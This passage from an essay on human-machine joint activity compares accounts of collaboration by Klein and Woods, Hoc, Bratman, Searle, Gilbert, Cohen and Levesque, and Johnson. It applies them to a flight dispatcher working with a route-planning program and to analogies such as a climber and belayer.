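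Motorists easily meet the criterion of interdependence. A driver slows down because the car in front does, and a driver who changes lanes relies on someone else to leave a gap. The influence is often mutual, since the other driver leaves the gap on seeing the indicator. Motorists even observe the duty that Alice and Bob neglected, which is to warn others not to expect the usual behaviour. For example, someone rushing a passenger to hospital may switch on the hazard lights.

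An intention to work together is harder to find among motorists, who do not set out to produce anything with each other. Smooth traffic may result from what they do, but Clark distinguishes results that people intend from those that merely emerge. He borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which people enter an auditorium one at a time and each politely sits behind whoever is nearest the front. The front third stays empty, although everyone might have preferred to fill it. Smooth traffic could emerge in a similar way, since a driver who regards other cars as dangerous moving objects, and obeys the rules only for fear of a crash or a fine, contributes to it as much as anyone.

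One way to rescue the example is to accept a weaker kind of common goal. Klein and colleagues write that some parties have no common goal except to work cooperatively so that each can reach a goal of their own. A driver who means to observe the rules along with everyone else would share that goal with the other drivers. Clark does define a joint activity by what the participants take to be a common set of goals, and he gives avoiding collisions on a crowded pavement as an instance of coordination. Perhaps motorists also share the goal of avoiding collisions, since a crash between two cars is a single event that both drivers are trying to prevent.

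But if that is enough for an intention to work together, the researchers certainly have one too. Both pairs then meet the intention criterion, and only interdependence distinguishes them. If the criterion keeps its original sense, an aim to carry out a joint project, neither pair is engaged in joint activity, because the motorists lack that aim and the researchers are not interdependent.

The chapter does not settle which reading is right. In their summary, Klein and colleagues move the intention to work together into the Basic Compact and list interdependence and an expectation that the activity will adapt to unexpected events as the criteria. They also promise to define coordination at the end of the chapter, but the 2004 draft contains no definition. The stricter reading is better for deciding what counts as collaboration, because the looser one would count any two drivers on the same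 stretch of road as collaborators. Excluding them loses little, since all the chapter's lessons about indicators, brake lights and hazard lights still apply to coordination.

### Requirements for machines

In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) named two characteristics that designers should build into automation from the beginning. Observability means that users can see what the automation is doing and what it will do next. Directability means that they can easily redirect it when they see a need to. They argued that many systems of people and machines work adequately only because resourceful people make up for machines that communicate poorly.

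A machine can offer its user both characteristics without monitoring what the user is doing. A car with clear instruments and responsive steering has a good deal of both. They would improve almost any automated system, but a system could have them and still be an ordinary tool.

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten challenges for making automation a "team player" in joint human-agent activity*, ask for more. Their article adapts the account of joint activity into a list for people who design intelligent machines, although they thought no machine then in prospect could enter fully into the kind of compact that people make. They present the challenges one by one. Several serve more than one purpose, but the ten can be sorted roughly by the condition that each mainly supports:

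| Condition | What the machine has to do |
|---|---|
| Basic Compact | Take on the duties of working together; negotiate goals; help keep the costs of coordination down |
| Interpredictability | Be predictable and predict others; make its status and intentions obvious; interpret its partners' signals |
| Common ground | Keep an adequate model of its partners' intentions and of how the work is going; help direct attention to what matters |
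| Directability | Accept redirection; treat plans as provisional and open to negotiation |

Interpredictability, unlike observability, requires the machine to follow what the person is doing as well as show what it is doing itself. A display of the machine's next step does not meet this requirement, because it cannot detect that the person has paused over something that looks wrong.

Klein and colleagues describe a study by Sarter and Woods (2000) in which cockpit automation took direction but was hard for airline pilots to predict. In a simulator, the pilots programmed the automation for a landing on one runway, including altitude limits at several points along the way. Air traffic control then moved them to the parallel runway. When a pilot entered the new runway, the automation accepted it and deleted all the altitude limits, although these still applied. The only sign was that two indications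 vanished from the displays. Of the 18 experienced pilots, four never noticed or understood what had happened. Of the 14 who did notice, 12 could not recover before the aircraft broke the limits.

The pilots easily redirected the automation, and it followed their instruction about the runway. But it also dropped the altitude limits, which surprised them because a human colleague would have known that the runway change didn't affect those limits and kept them. The study is good evidence that directability is not enough by itself for joint activity, though it covers only one design of one cockpit system.

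Automation can also fail to draw attention to a growing problem. When ice builds up on a wing, an autopilot can compensate for the uneven lift without showing that it is working harder. The crew may learn of the problem only when the automation reaches its limit and they suddenly have to take over. A human pilot would have remarked that the aircraft was becoming difficult to hold. The usual remedy is an alarm that sounds when a value crosses a fixed threshold, but such alarms tend to sound too often or too late. Klein and colleagues report more success with signals that pilots can feel, which let them monitor the automation without interrupting their work.

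Designers cannot simply maximise all ten qualities. Klein, Woods and colleagues point out that a machine that adapts to its operator's way of working becomes less predictable, which may make operators more reluctant to adapt to it.

None of the ten items on the list is about interdependence. The article covers machines that already interact with people in significant ways, so it assumes that the machine's work depends on the person's. The list is therefore of limited help with the dispatcher. An engineer could make a planning program open, predictable and easy to redirect, and an airline could still use it in version C, where nobody redirects it.

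### Hoc's weaker definition

The French psychologist Jean-Michel Hoc proposed a definition of cooperation that avoids the problem with motorists and does not require the agents to share a goal. In *Towards a Cognitive Approach to Human-Machine Cooperation in Dynamic Situations* (2001), he set two minimal conditions. First, each agent pursues goals and can interfere with the other's goals, resources or procedures. Second, each tries to manage that interference to make their separate activities, or any common task, easier.

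On this definition, motorists cooperate whenever they make room for each other, whether or not they share a project. The two researchers do not cooperate while drafting, because they do not get in each other's way. They would start cooperating if both wanted to use the same table of results and they decided whose half it should go in. Hoc's conditions therefore classify the two examples as Klein and colleagues wanted, without relying on a doubtful intention.

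Hoc uses "cooperation" differently from Roschelle and Teasley, by whose definition researchers who each write half a paper are clearly cooperating. His conditions are also only a minimum for collaboration. Two rival airlines that need the same gate at six o'clock may bargain until one agrees to arrive later. They have managed the interference between their goals, but neither is helping the other run an airline. Hoc's conditions are still useful to a designer who has to stop people and automation from obstructing each other, which can be most of the problem in a cockpit like the one at Nagoya.

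### The dispatcher's three versions

Version A, in which the dispatcher and the program plan twenty flights each, has the same structure as the split paper. Replacing the program with a human colleague would not change this, because the two colleagues would still plan their flights without reference to each other. If two of the flights needed the same aircraft, the *results* would depend on each other, since the two flights could not both depart as planned, but the planners' actions would not, because neither planner would know about the clash. They would not be cooperating by Hoc's definition either, because nobody would be managing the interference between the two halves. If the program flagged the clash and the dispatcher then moved one of the flights, the pair would be cooperating in Hoc's sense over that aircraft and working interdependently on those two flights, while the other 38 remained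 parallel work.

Version B meets the criterion of interdependence. The program recalculates the fuel because the dispatcher moved the track, and the dispatcher reconsiders the departure time because the program changed it. Two human colleagues who worked like this and meant to settle the routes together would meet both criteria. Before we could say the same of the dispatcher and the program, we would have to show that the program can intend anything, or have goals in the sense that Hoc's definition requires.

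Even so, version B could go badly. The dispatcher moved the track south because the northern airports were short of gates. If the program treats each change as a fresh start, as the cockpit automation did when it discarded the altitude limits, its next proposal may restore a northern airport as the backup without flagging the change. The dispatcher would have to check every revision against decisions made an hour earlier. The dispatcher's and the program's actions would still be interdependent, but the effort of coordinating them might outweigh the benefit.

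In version C the dependence runs mostly one way. The dispatcher cannot sign until there is a plan, but nothing the dispatcher does affects the routes in it. A dispatcher may intend to produce the day's routes together with the program and still contribute nothing to them, much as the two researchers intended to write a paper together but wrote separate halves. If the dispatcher reads the plan and sends back three routes because of the gate shortage, and the program replans them, then each party's actions depend on the other's for those three routes. Hoc would also find cooperation there, provided that the program counts as an agent with goals, because a plan that relies on the northern airports interferes with the dispatcher's goals that evening, and the dispatcher sends the routes back to deal with that interference.

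The signature is poor evidence of any of this. Klein and colleagues take from Clark the idea of a ladder, in which the recipient has to attend to a message, perceive its contents, understand them and then act. They consider it fairly safe to infer the lower steps from the higher ones, because people who act on a message have probably read it. That inference is much weaker for a form that takes effect as soon as somebody signs it, because a dispatcher can sign forty routes without looking at any of them.

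## Philosophical accounts of acting together

Klein and colleagues require the parties to a joint activity to intend to work together, but leave open what such an intention consists of. Philosophers have tried to answer that question using small examples, such as two people singing a duet, painting a house or going for a walk. They wrote about people, so suppose again that a second human dispatcher replaces the program. The two dispatchers, Ines and Paul, plan separately in version A and settle every route together in version B.

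Version A can come about in two ways. A manager may halve the list and give each dispatcher twenty flights, or Ines and Paul may agree that she will take the morning flights and he the afternoon ones. The working day then looks the same in both cases. Klein and colleagues would call the planning parallel activity either way, but several philosophers think the agreement makes a difference.

### Bratman's shared cooperative activity

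Bratman (1992), in *Shared Cooperative Activity*, identifies three features of fully cooperative joint action. The parties are mutually responsive: each tries to fit his actions to the other's intentions and actions, knowing that the other is trying to do the same. Each is committed to the joint activity, though perhaps for different reasons. Each is also committed to mutual support, which means being prepared to help the other play her part. For example, a duet singer who sees his partner lose her place will help her find it.

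Bratman then requires each singer to intend that *the two of them* sing the duet, which is more than intending to sing one's own part. The definition has to describe the activity in words that do not already imply cooperation. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, finds this restriction somewhat superfluous, but without it the definition would be circular.

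Each participant must also intend that they act together because of both their intentions, and through subplans that mesh. A gangster who intends that he and another man go to New York, with the other man locked in the boot of the car, fails this condition because his plan bypasses the other man's intentions. Subplans mesh if there is some way of doing the job that carries out both of them. Two painters' subplans do not mesh if one insists on a red house and the other on a blue one, but they probably do if one cares only about the colour and the other only about the price. Finally, all of this must be common knowledge between them.

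These conditions allow for division of labour. *Socially Extended Cognition and Shared Intentionality* applies them to Cindy and Bert, who are publishing a book together. Cindy chooses the font size, and Bert decides on punctuation and does not care about the font. Neither knows every detail of the plan, but the article holds that they satisfy Bratman's conditions for a shared intention. Ines and Paul also satisfy them if they agreed to split the day's forty flights because each wanted the pair to plan them all. If a manager halved the list and each cares only about his or her own twenty, neither intends that the pair plan all forty, so they share no intention.

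### Prepackaged cooperation and the unhelpful singers

People can share an intention without engaging in shared cooperative activity. Bratman shows this with two borderline cases.

In prepackaged cooperation, the parties work out beforehand who will do what, then each carries out a role with no further interaction. They respond to each other's intentions while planning, but neither responds to what the other does during the work, so the case lacks mutual responsiveness in action. Version A after the talk over coffee is almost exactly this case.

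The unhelpful singers are performing a duet in front of an audience. Each expects the other to get the notes right and carefully fits his own notes to the other's. But neither would help if the other stumbled, because each would rather see the other embarrassed than finish the song. They are responsive to each other throughout, but they lack the commitment to mutual support.

Bratman accepts what the planners and the singers do as jointly intentional, but not as shared cooperative activity. On his account, a shared intention consists of what the parties intend and what they know about each other's intentions, and both pairs have the right intentions. The planners each intended that the two of them do the job through the roles they had settled on, and the singers each intend that they sing the duet. The planners fall short of shared cooperative activity because they don't carry out their intention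 in the way it requires, and the singers because they aren't ready to help each other if the duet falters.

Bratman asks only for modest support, which he calls minimal cooperative stability. Hoffman describes this as a commitment to help in *some* relevant circumstance. Paul does not have to stay until midnight to finish Ines's flights, but there must be some difficulty he would help her out of.

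Hoffman also suggests that responsiveness and support are a single requirement, with support extending responsiveness. The borderline cases count against this, because the singers respond without supporting, and planners who have prepackaged their work can be willing to help without responding. Paul may be willing to take over Ines's flights if she falls ill but have no idea between nine and six how she is getting on, so his willingness is of little use to her unless she asks.

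Version A has more trouble meeting the conditions in Bratman's 2014 book. Ludwig's *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* sets out these conditions, one of which is that the shared intention must lead to the joint act through "public mutual responsiveness in sub-intention and action". This condition applies to any acting on a shared intention, not only to especially cooperative activity. Read strictly, it implies that Ines and Paul shared an intention over coffee but did not carry it out together.

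### Searle's business-school graduates

John Searle, in *Collective Intentions and Actions* (1990), denied that a shared intention can be built out of individual ones. He thought that a person who acts with others has a special kind of intention, of the form "we are doing this", and that his intention to do his own part derives from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* explains this with Searle's example of people who run to a shelter. They may be strangers getting out of the rain, or performers in a piece that calls for them all to run there. The movements can be the same in both cases, and Searle locates the difference in what the runners intend. *Shared Agency* warns that it may be premature to conclude that the difference has to be internal.

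Searle's other example involves no coordinated movements. As Tieffenbach (2013) retells it, some businessmen learned at business school that they can best help humanity by pursuing their own selfish interests, in line with Adam Smith's invisible hand, and each forms an intention to do so. They have the same goal and may all know this about each other, but Searle denies that they have a collective intention. If the graduates instead meet on graduation day and make a pact to help humanity together, by each pursuing his own interests, Searle says they do have a collective intention.

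After the pact, the graduates may never speak to each other again, and may even try to put each other out of business. If they are still acting together, then acting together cannot require continuing interaction. That would rule out Klein and colleagues' criterion of interdependence, and also Bratman's mutual responsiveness if he meant it as a condition on every joint action.

Searle's example is good evidence that a pact changes what people intend, but weaker evidence that what they do afterwards is one joint activity. If one graduate gives up business after ten years to become a monk, the others can carry on without noticing, since their plan never required them to fit their actions to his. Ines and Paul have a better claim to be acting jointly, because their halves have to add up to a single plan. If Ines stops after five flights, the airline has fifteen aircraft with no route, and someone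 has to deal with them. One can therefore accept Searle's verdict about the pact and still require more before calling the years that follow a collaboration.

Searle's account also allows one party to have a collective intention alone. He thought even a brain in a vat could intend something in the "we" form. Suppose the manager halved the list. Ines may think of her twenty flights as her part of what she and Paul are doing, while Paul thinks only about getting home. On Searle's view, Ines has the collective intention and is mistaken about Paul. A collective intention in this sense is therefore not enough to establish that two people are collaborating, since one of them can have it while the other takes no part.

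### Gilbert and the right to complain

Suppose Sue is out for a walk when Jack starts walking beside her. In *Walking Together*, Gilbert (1990) asks what more is needed for them to be on a walk together. In Gilbert's view, it isn't enough that both want to keep walking side by side and each knows the other wants this, even if each tells the other that this is their own goal.

Gilbert shows what matching wishes lack by imagining that Jack draws ahead of Sue. If they are on a walk together, Jack has an obligation to notice the gap and do something about it, and Sue is entitled to rebuke him, perhaps by calling out impatiently or telling him that he will have to slow down. If they merely have matching wishes, Jack may be imprudent to walk off, since he will lose the company he wanted, but Sue has no standing to complain. Gilbert doubts that the obligation is moral, because people who lack the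 concept of a moral duty could presumably still go for a walk together.

According to Gilbert, the obligation arises when each person shows the other a readiness to join forces. For example, Jack asks whether he may join Sue, and Sue says that she would like some company. They have now offered their wills to a "pool of wills" dedicated to one goal, and have become what Gilbert calls a plural subject. Gilbert later describes this as a joint commitment. As in Clark's account, each commits on condition that the other does, so both become bound at the same moment and neither can cancel the commitment alone. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert (2022) says that each party needs the others' agreement to leave early.

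This explains what Searle's pact adds. After making it, the graduates could rebuke one of their number for becoming a monk, whereas before it he would have let nobody down. It also explains what Ines and Paul did over coffee. If Paul goes home at noon with fifteen flights unplanned, Ines can complain to him in her own right. If a manager had halved the list, she might have to complain to the manager instead.

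Gilbert's walkers even divide some labour. Jack keeps telling Sue to choose which way they turn, and after a while she chooses without being asked. When Jack later picks a path himself, she says she thought she was supposed to make the decisions, and he apologises. On Gilbert's account, they had come to accept this arrangement jointly, so he owed it to her to keep to it. Parties can therefore share a commitment to how they divide tasks. If Paul planned one of Ines's flights without asking, he might save her an hour, but she could still object that the flight was hers to plan.

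Bratman (2008) denies that such obligations are essential, arguing that singers who disclaim all obligations to each other can still act together. In *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together*, he imagines two people who agree to walk to the bank while each secretly intends to stop on the way. They may well owe each other something, but neither intends that they walk to the bank, so he finds no shared intention that could explain how they coordinate. If anything, he says, their intentions would explain why their coordination breaks down.

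The insincere walkers are a problem for the view that an agreement proves joint action. Ines and Paul could agree over coffee while each intended to leave the work to the other. Each would then have a right to complain, but they would still have no plan by evening. The standing to rebuke that Gilbert describes is better evidence of what two people have undertaken than of what they are doing. It also does little to distinguish version A from version B, since Ines could rebuke Paul in either, though in version A she would find out later that she had a reason to.

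### The joint persistent goal

Cohen and Levesque came to the subject from artificial intelligence, and in *Teamwork* (1991) they wanted a definition precise enough to build into software agents. They count a convoy as teamwork, but not ordinary traffic. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) presents the same theory in logical notation.

They start with commitment in a single agent. An agent has a persistent goal if he believes he has not reached it, wants to reach it, and will go on wanting to until he comes to believe that it has been met, that it is impossible, or that the reason for pursuing it has gone.

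Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Hector J. Levesque et al.'s On Acting Together*, explains why this cannot be extended to a team just by replacing each belief with a mutual belief, one that everybody holds and knows that the others hold. Mutual beliefs are the same for every member, but one member may privately discover that the goal is impossible. He can then no longer pursue it, and the others do not know that anything has changed. A definition that required everyone to keep pursuing the goal until they all gave it up would fail at that moment.

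Cohen and Levesque therefore use a weaker kind of individual goal. A member has the weak goal if he believes the goal is still unmet and wants the team to meet it. He also has it if he has privately concluded that the goal is met, impossible or pointless, and now wants the whole team to know this. A team has a joint persistent goal when the following conditions hold:

1. The members mutually believe that they have not yet met the goal.
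2. They mutually know that all of them want to meet it.
3. Until they mutually believe that the goal is met, impossible or pointless, they will go on mutually believing that each member has it as a weak goal.

The duty to tell the others follows from the last condition. Suppose Paul hears that the airline has cancelled the next day's entire schedule. If planning the flights were only his personal goal, he could drop it and go home. As a member of a team with a joint persistent goal, he has to make sure that Ines knows too. The same holds if he discovers that the forty flights cannot all be planned, or that somebody has already planned them. Levesque and colleagues consider this an important consequence of their theory, because it predicts which messages team members will often need to send.

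Someone who knows that his partner will report such news can safely keep working. Ines does not need to ring Paul every hour to check that the job is still on. Alice and Bob's convoy went wrong because neither could rely on such a report.

Version A can satisfy this definition unless it forbids all contact between Ines and Paul. The definition requires people to be ready to communicate, so two people who agreed on a split can have a joint persistent goal even if they work in silence all day. But as soon as one of them privately learns that the plan is finished or hopeless, that person is committed to telling the other, which is impossible if they are never allowed contact.

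The definition also doesn't require members to check on the whole effort, which matters when work is divided. *On Acting Together* opens by saying that a team must be "aware of and care about" the status of the whole effort, but the three conditions only require members to report what they happen to discover. If one of Ines's flights and one of Paul's need the same aircraft, neither discovers the clash, so neither fails in the duty to report it.

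### An account that asks for less intention

Most of these accounts concern what people plan and commit themselves to. *Skilled we-intentionality* objects that neither Bratman nor Searle explains how partners coordinate while they are acting. For example, two people who share an intention to move a sofa can still get it stuck in a doorway if they don't coordinate their movements.

*A minimal architecture for joint action* (Vesper, Butterfill and colleagues, 2010) starts from coordination and sets out the minimum an individual needs to take part in a joint action. She has to represent the goal and her own task, and grasp that reaching the goal takes more than she can contribute, but she need not represent her partner's task. She also needs to monitor how the action is going and predict what will happen next. She can make coordination simpler, for instance by moving less variably so that her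 partner can predict her. This list includes neither a shared intention in Bratman's sense nor a joint commitment in Gilbert's, though people who have either can use the same processes.

The account demands little of people's minds, but it is no more likely to count version A as joint action. Ines and Paul each know that forty flights are more than one person's share. Beyond that, neither has to predict or adjust to the other's movements or decisions, so the processes that make an action joint play no part. Some psychologists exclude version A by definition. *What's Yours Is Mine* (2026) describes joint action as a process in which people coordinate their actions and mental states in real time. That definition suits laboratory tasks lasting a few seconds better than office work, where two colleagues may pass drafts back and forth over a week.

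### Cooperation among employees

In a large organisation, people often keep to their own tasks because somebody else designed the division of labour. Shapiro (2011), in *Massively Shared Agency*, objects that the standard accounts assume committed participants and so miss much large-scale shared work. He opens by quoting Marx, who says that the connection between wage-labourers' tasks confronts them as "a plan drawn up by the capitalist".

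Salomone-Sehr argues in *Cooperation* that someone on an assembly line can cooperate with her colleagues even if she does not care about the firm's profits and does not know what her task contributes to the product. She does her job as her role requires. The workers also lack a joint commitment of Gilbert's kind, because Gilbert holds that the parties have to create it themselves, and employees may have had no part in creating their roles. The firm may have ends, such as higher output, and may arrange staggered shifts to serve them, but that does not show that the employees intend those ends, separately or as a group.

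Salomone-Sehr also argues that sharing an intention does not guarantee cooperation, because people can share an intention even while one coerces or exploits the other. On Salomone-Sehr's resulting definition, people cooperate if their activities are coordinated in ways that do not undermine anyone's agency. Ines and Paul could therefore be cooperating when a manager halves the list, provided the manager's list is enough to coordinate their work and neither acts under duress.

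This is a plausible account of the everyday word, and close to Roschelle and Teasley's use of "cooperation" for divided work. It is too weak to define collaboration in the stronger sense, because it would count almost everyone in a well-run office as collaborating, even people who have never heard of each other. The point about coercion is harder to dismiss. Klein and colleagues allow that a boss may assign people to a joint activity, and those people could meet all the conditions on responsiveness and reporting whether or not they were free to object.

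The table's entries for version B assume that Ines and Paul both want to settle the routes together and have made this clear to each other. The entries for version A assume that a pair who agreed on the split meant it.

| Account | A, split by a manager | A, split by agreement | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bratman, shared intention | Only if each intends that the two of them plan all forty flights, and both know this | They share the intention, though the 2014 conditions cast doubt on whether they carry it out together | Yes |
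| Bratman, shared cooperative activity | No | No, because they do not respond to each other while working | Yes, if each would help the other |
| Searle | Only if each does one half as part of what they are doing together | Yes | Yes |
| Gilbert | No, unless they have shown each other that they are ready to join forces | Yes | Yes |
| Cohen and Levesque | No, unless they mutually know that both want the whole plan finished and would report its status | Yes, if each would tell the other that the plan was finished, impossible or pointless | Yes, on the same condition |
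| Vesper and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Salomone-Sehr | Yes, if the list coordinates their work and neither is coerced or exploited | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if neither is coerced or exploited |

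## When one party does all the work

In version C the program plans all forty flights and the dispatcher signs the result. Philosophers who write about duets and walks say little about such cases, because both people in their examples are visibly doing something. David Woods gives a short argument against calling it collaboration: "It's not cooperation if either you do it all or I do it all."

### Where the sentence comes from

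Klein and colleagues quote the sentence where they introduce the intention behind joint activity, and credit it to Woods's 2002 paper on the effects of new technology. Bradshaw, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Policy-Based Coordination in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, quote the same words and cite the same paper. But Woods's published paper does not contain them. It names four families of laws about cognitive work, including the Laws of Collaboration, and tells readers they can get a draft of the laws from him. The sentence probably comes from that draft. The attribution to Woods is safe in any case, since he co-wrote the chapter by Klein and colleagues. According to Sanderson, Woods's 2006 book with Hollnagel describes the individual laws within each family.

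Both papers use the sentence to explain what makes an activity joint, so "cooperation" here means something close to collaboration in the stronger sense, rather than the division of labour that Roschelle and Teasley call cooperation.

It is less clear why the sentence counts as a law. Woods presents his laws as regularities that researchers have found by watching people work with new technology. He grants that they are odd, because designers are free to ignore them, and says that people notice them through the bad consequences of breaking them. No designer can break the sentence about cooperation, because it only defines when the word "cooperation" doesn't apply. It becomes a law of Woods's kind if we add that systems in which one side does everything tend to work badly, but that is a separate claim and needs evidence from workplaces.

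### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument about the word has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Two parties collaborate only if each of them contributes to the work.
2. If one party does all the work, the other contributes nothing to it.
3. So if one party does all the work, the two are not collaborating.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the argument can only rule collaboration out. In version A, both parties do plenty of work and so pass Woods's test, yet they still aren't collaborating under most accounts that require interaction.

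The first premise is plausible, but it depends on what counts as a contribution. It cannot require a product that no one could make alone, because one of the reasons Klein and colleagues give for working jointly is enrichment, in which each party could do the task alone but expects a better result from adding a second point of view. Woods's sentence is about who does the work, so it doesn't rule out collaboration with a partner who could have done it all alone. Bradshaw and colleagues ask only that the parties intend a "genuine joint product", whether or not one of them could have made it alone.

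Klein and colleagues also list resilience, which means that partners check each other's work and recover from errors. Resilience is hard to account for if a contribution is measured by its effect on the product. Suppose a colleague checks Ines's twenty routes on Monday and finds a mistake, then checks twenty more on Tuesday and finds none. The colleague did the same job on both days, but only Monday's routes changed, and it would be strange to say that the colleague contributed only on Monday. A better test is whether the check *would* have changed the work if something had been wrong with it. By that test, the colleague also contributed on Tuesday, but someone who signed off without opening the file would not have contributed.

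### All of which work?

The second premise depends on what "all the work" covers. It may mean the taskwork alone, or the taskwork and the teamwork together.

If "all the work" means only the taskwork, the premise is false. A dispatcher who reads the plan and sends back three routes because of a gate shortage has done no planning, but those three routes change as a result. If "all the work" includes teamwork, the premise is true but covers far fewer cases, and it doesn't cover version C if the dispatcher has reviewed any of the program's work. A critic of version C might use the narrow meaning to describe the case ("the program does everything") and the broad one to defend the premise ("so the dispatcher contributes nothing"), but the argument works only if both steps use the same meaning.

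Whether one party does all the work also depends on the period considered. Klein and colleagues open their chapter with two anaesthesiologists in an operation on a brain aneurysm. During a quiet phase, the attending, who was the senior of the two, left to check on another case. The patient's heart rate then fell. The resident who had stayed behind treated the problem and paged his colleague, but the treatment overshot and the heart began to beat too fast, which is less dangerous in this operation. When the attending returned, he glanced at the monitors and remarked on the fast rate. The resident answered that it was better than a slow one. This reply was enough to correct the attending's understanding of what had happened, and the two could start looking for the cause.

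The resident did everything while the heart rate was falling. Whether one party did all the work depends on whether we count only those few minutes as the activity or the whole operation, in which two people worked closely together. People who act jointly can work alone for a while, as co-authors do when they outline an article together and draft it separately. So the objection to version C has to be that nothing joint happens before or after the planning, rather than that the program does the planning by itself.

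Effort is also a poor guide to whether two parties are collaborating. Bradshaw and colleagues mention the experience of having a five-year-old help with the dishes. The adult may have as much to do as before, because they now have to watch the child instead of washing the plates. The child may have washed every plate, but no parent would say the child did all the work. But the parent's effort doesn't prove that the two collaborated, since prison guards also work hard at watching people they aren't collaborating with.

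Machines rarely take over so much that the people around them have nothing to do. Woods quotes a review of Gulf War equipment that designers had meant to ease the burden on operators. According to the review, armed forces almost always used the advances to demand more from operators instead. The review covers only one war, but Woods finds the same pattern in studies of other fields. He also insists that people create, operate and modify machines for human purposes, however autonomous the machines are under some conditions. For example, somebody told the planning program how to weigh fuel against delay. But engineers and managers do this work, and it does not mean that the dispatcher who signs the plan helped to make it.

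Woods's broader view of cognition could make his sentence empty. In describing the Laws of Collaboration, he writes that cognitive work always takes place among several parties, with moments of private thought in between. If this is true of all cognitive work, nobody ever does all of it, and the sentence excludes nothing. The sentence is useful only if it is about a particular task and the parties to that task.

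### Fully autonomous and not autonomous at all

People often express the worry about version C by calling the program autonomous. Johnson and colleagues distinguish two everyday senses of that word. Self-sufficiency is the degree to which something works without outside help. A robot vacuum cleaner that can clean a room unaided has a good deal of it. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, and the Mars rover had little, because NASA's engineers controlled it tightly. The two can develop at different times. On Johnson and colleagues' account, the builders of unmanned aircraft first worked on self-sufficiency, so that the machines could fly stably and follow waypoints. They turned only later to what they were willing to let the aircraft do without direction.

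The distinction matters most in an example that they adapted from the ten levels of automation. They took level 6 from the original table and added a reporting function from level 8, so that one level contained all the basic elements. The work then runs as follows:

1. The person asks for options, and the computer finds them.
2. The person asks for a selection, and the computer selects an action.
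3. The person approves the action, and the computer starts it.
4. The person may ask what happened, and the computer reports.

The computer finds the options, chooses one and carries it out, so it does all the taskwork and is fully autonomous in the sense of self-sufficiency. But it takes none of these steps until the person asks or approves, so it has no autonomy in the sense of self-directedness. Its position on the scale, a little above the middle, describes neither fact.

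A computer can be completely self-sufficient and do all the work, yet do nothing on its own, because a person still makes every decision to proceed. Woods's sentence is usually read as a complaint about the computer doing all the work.

Johnson and colleagues' judgement of whether a computer is self-directed depends on whether it needs a person's approval. At level 6 of the shortened list that most writers use, the computer gives the person a limited time to object and then acts. A distracted person would hold up a computer that needed approval but lets this one go ahead, so it directs itself exactly when nobody is paying attention. Version C formally requires approval, because the plan does not take effect unsigned, but in an office where the dispatcher signs every plan out of habit, it behaves like a system in which the person has only a veto.

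The person in the altered level 6 does not necessarily collaborate with anything either. Requests and approvals are teamwork by definition, but someone buying a drink from a vending machine also asks for the options, confirms a choice and waits for delivery. A person can control whether each step happens without having a say in what it produces. To have that say, something the person knows or wants has to reach the computer along with the request.

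### What the parties in version C need from each other

Johnson and colleagues fill in their table of dependencies for the altered level 6. They say the person needs an action to approve, and could also use the reasoning behind it and the computer's level of confidence. To select an action, the computer needs to be asked, and could also use the person's preferences.

These entries describe either hard interdependence, where one party cannot proceed without the other, or soft interdependence, where a party benefits from help it could do without. Examples of soft interdependence include a colleague telling you they're running late and a friend offering to collect your prescription on the way past the chemist. In the altered level 6, the request for a final report is soft because the action goes ahead whether or not anyone asks for the report.

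Here is the same kind of table for version C, with the soft entries showing what the two parties could usefully exchange:

| Stage | What the dispatcher does | What the dispatcher needs from the program | What the program does | What the program needs from the dispatcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Nothing | Soft: early notice of difficult flights | Finds and selects all forty routes | Soft: news of gate shortages; preferences between fuel and delay |
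| Approval | Signs the plan | Hard: a finished plan. Soft: reasons for unusual routes; a mark on doubtful forecasts | Puts the signed plan into effect | Hard: a signature. Soft: objections and new constraints |
| Follow-up | May ask how the flights are going | Soft: progress reports | Reports when asked | Soft: which delays matter most |

Only two entries are hard, the finished plan and the signature, and both are present however carelessly the dispatcher signs. A careful dispatcher differs from a careless one only in using several of the soft entries, while the careless one uses none.

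The program needs a signature, but any signature will do, and it carries no information about gates, storms or anything else that could improve a route. An analyst who looked only for hard dependencies would find one in each direction and might wrongly conclude that the pair were interdependent.

Some hard dependencies do affect the work. The airline could require the dispatcher to enter the number of free gates at each airport before the program would start. The dispatcher's knowledge would then affect all forty routes, through a dependency as hard as the signature. A dependency of either kind matters for collaboration only if what one party supplies can change what the other does with the task.

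Soft interdependence also shows that a very capable program can still be a collaborator. Help is optional only if the party receiving it could have managed without it. Johnson and colleagues therefore treat some independence as a prerequisite of interdependence, and describe good design as a progression from dependence through independence to interdependence. They suggest, from their own observations, that support for soft interdependence separates great teams from good ones. They give no measurements and complain that researchers have paid the subject too little attention, so this is best treated as a promising guess. It does fit the dispatcher's office, where a program that could not plan a flight by itself would be useless as a partner or a tool.

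### The belayer, the standby pilot and the architect's client

In some arrangements between people, one party seems to do all the work. These are easier to judge than version C because nobody doubts that both parties are agents.

A climber goes up a rock face while a belayer manages the rope from the ground. If the task is getting up the rock, the climber does all of it. If she does not fall, the rope never has to hold her weight, and she may take the same route she would have climbed alone. Yet the two are plainly climbing together. The belayer watches her the whole time, paying out rope when she moves up and taking it in when she steps back. The climber tries moves that she would not risk without him, and warns him before a hard one. Each keeps responding to the other, and the belayer's readiness to catch her is a clear case of mutual support. Judging by the taskwork alone would miss this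 collaboration.

A standby pilot waits at the airport in case a colleague falls ill, but the flight leaves with its planned crew. The standby pilot has also contributed something, because the airline could not have promised the flight as confidently if nobody had been waiting. But he has not flown it together with the crew. He doesn't know how the flight is going, and nothing the crew does while airborne changes what he does. The belayer is also ready to step in but, unlike the standby pilot, follows the climb.

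The architect's client is a harder case, because a client may or may not be a collaborator when the architect makes every drawing. One client hands over a list of requirements, goes abroad for six months and comes back to a finished design. Another looks at sketches every fortnight, says that the kitchen is too dark, learns that a bigger window would mean losing the pantry, and decides that she can live without a pantry. The second client has helped to design the house, because her objections shaped the drawings and the architect's answers changed what she wanted, whereas the first has commissioned it. The two cases differ because the second client and the architect could each respond to what the other had just done. The amount of influence does not separate them, since the first client's list may have greatly influenced the result, perhaps more than the second client's remarks about the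 kitchen.

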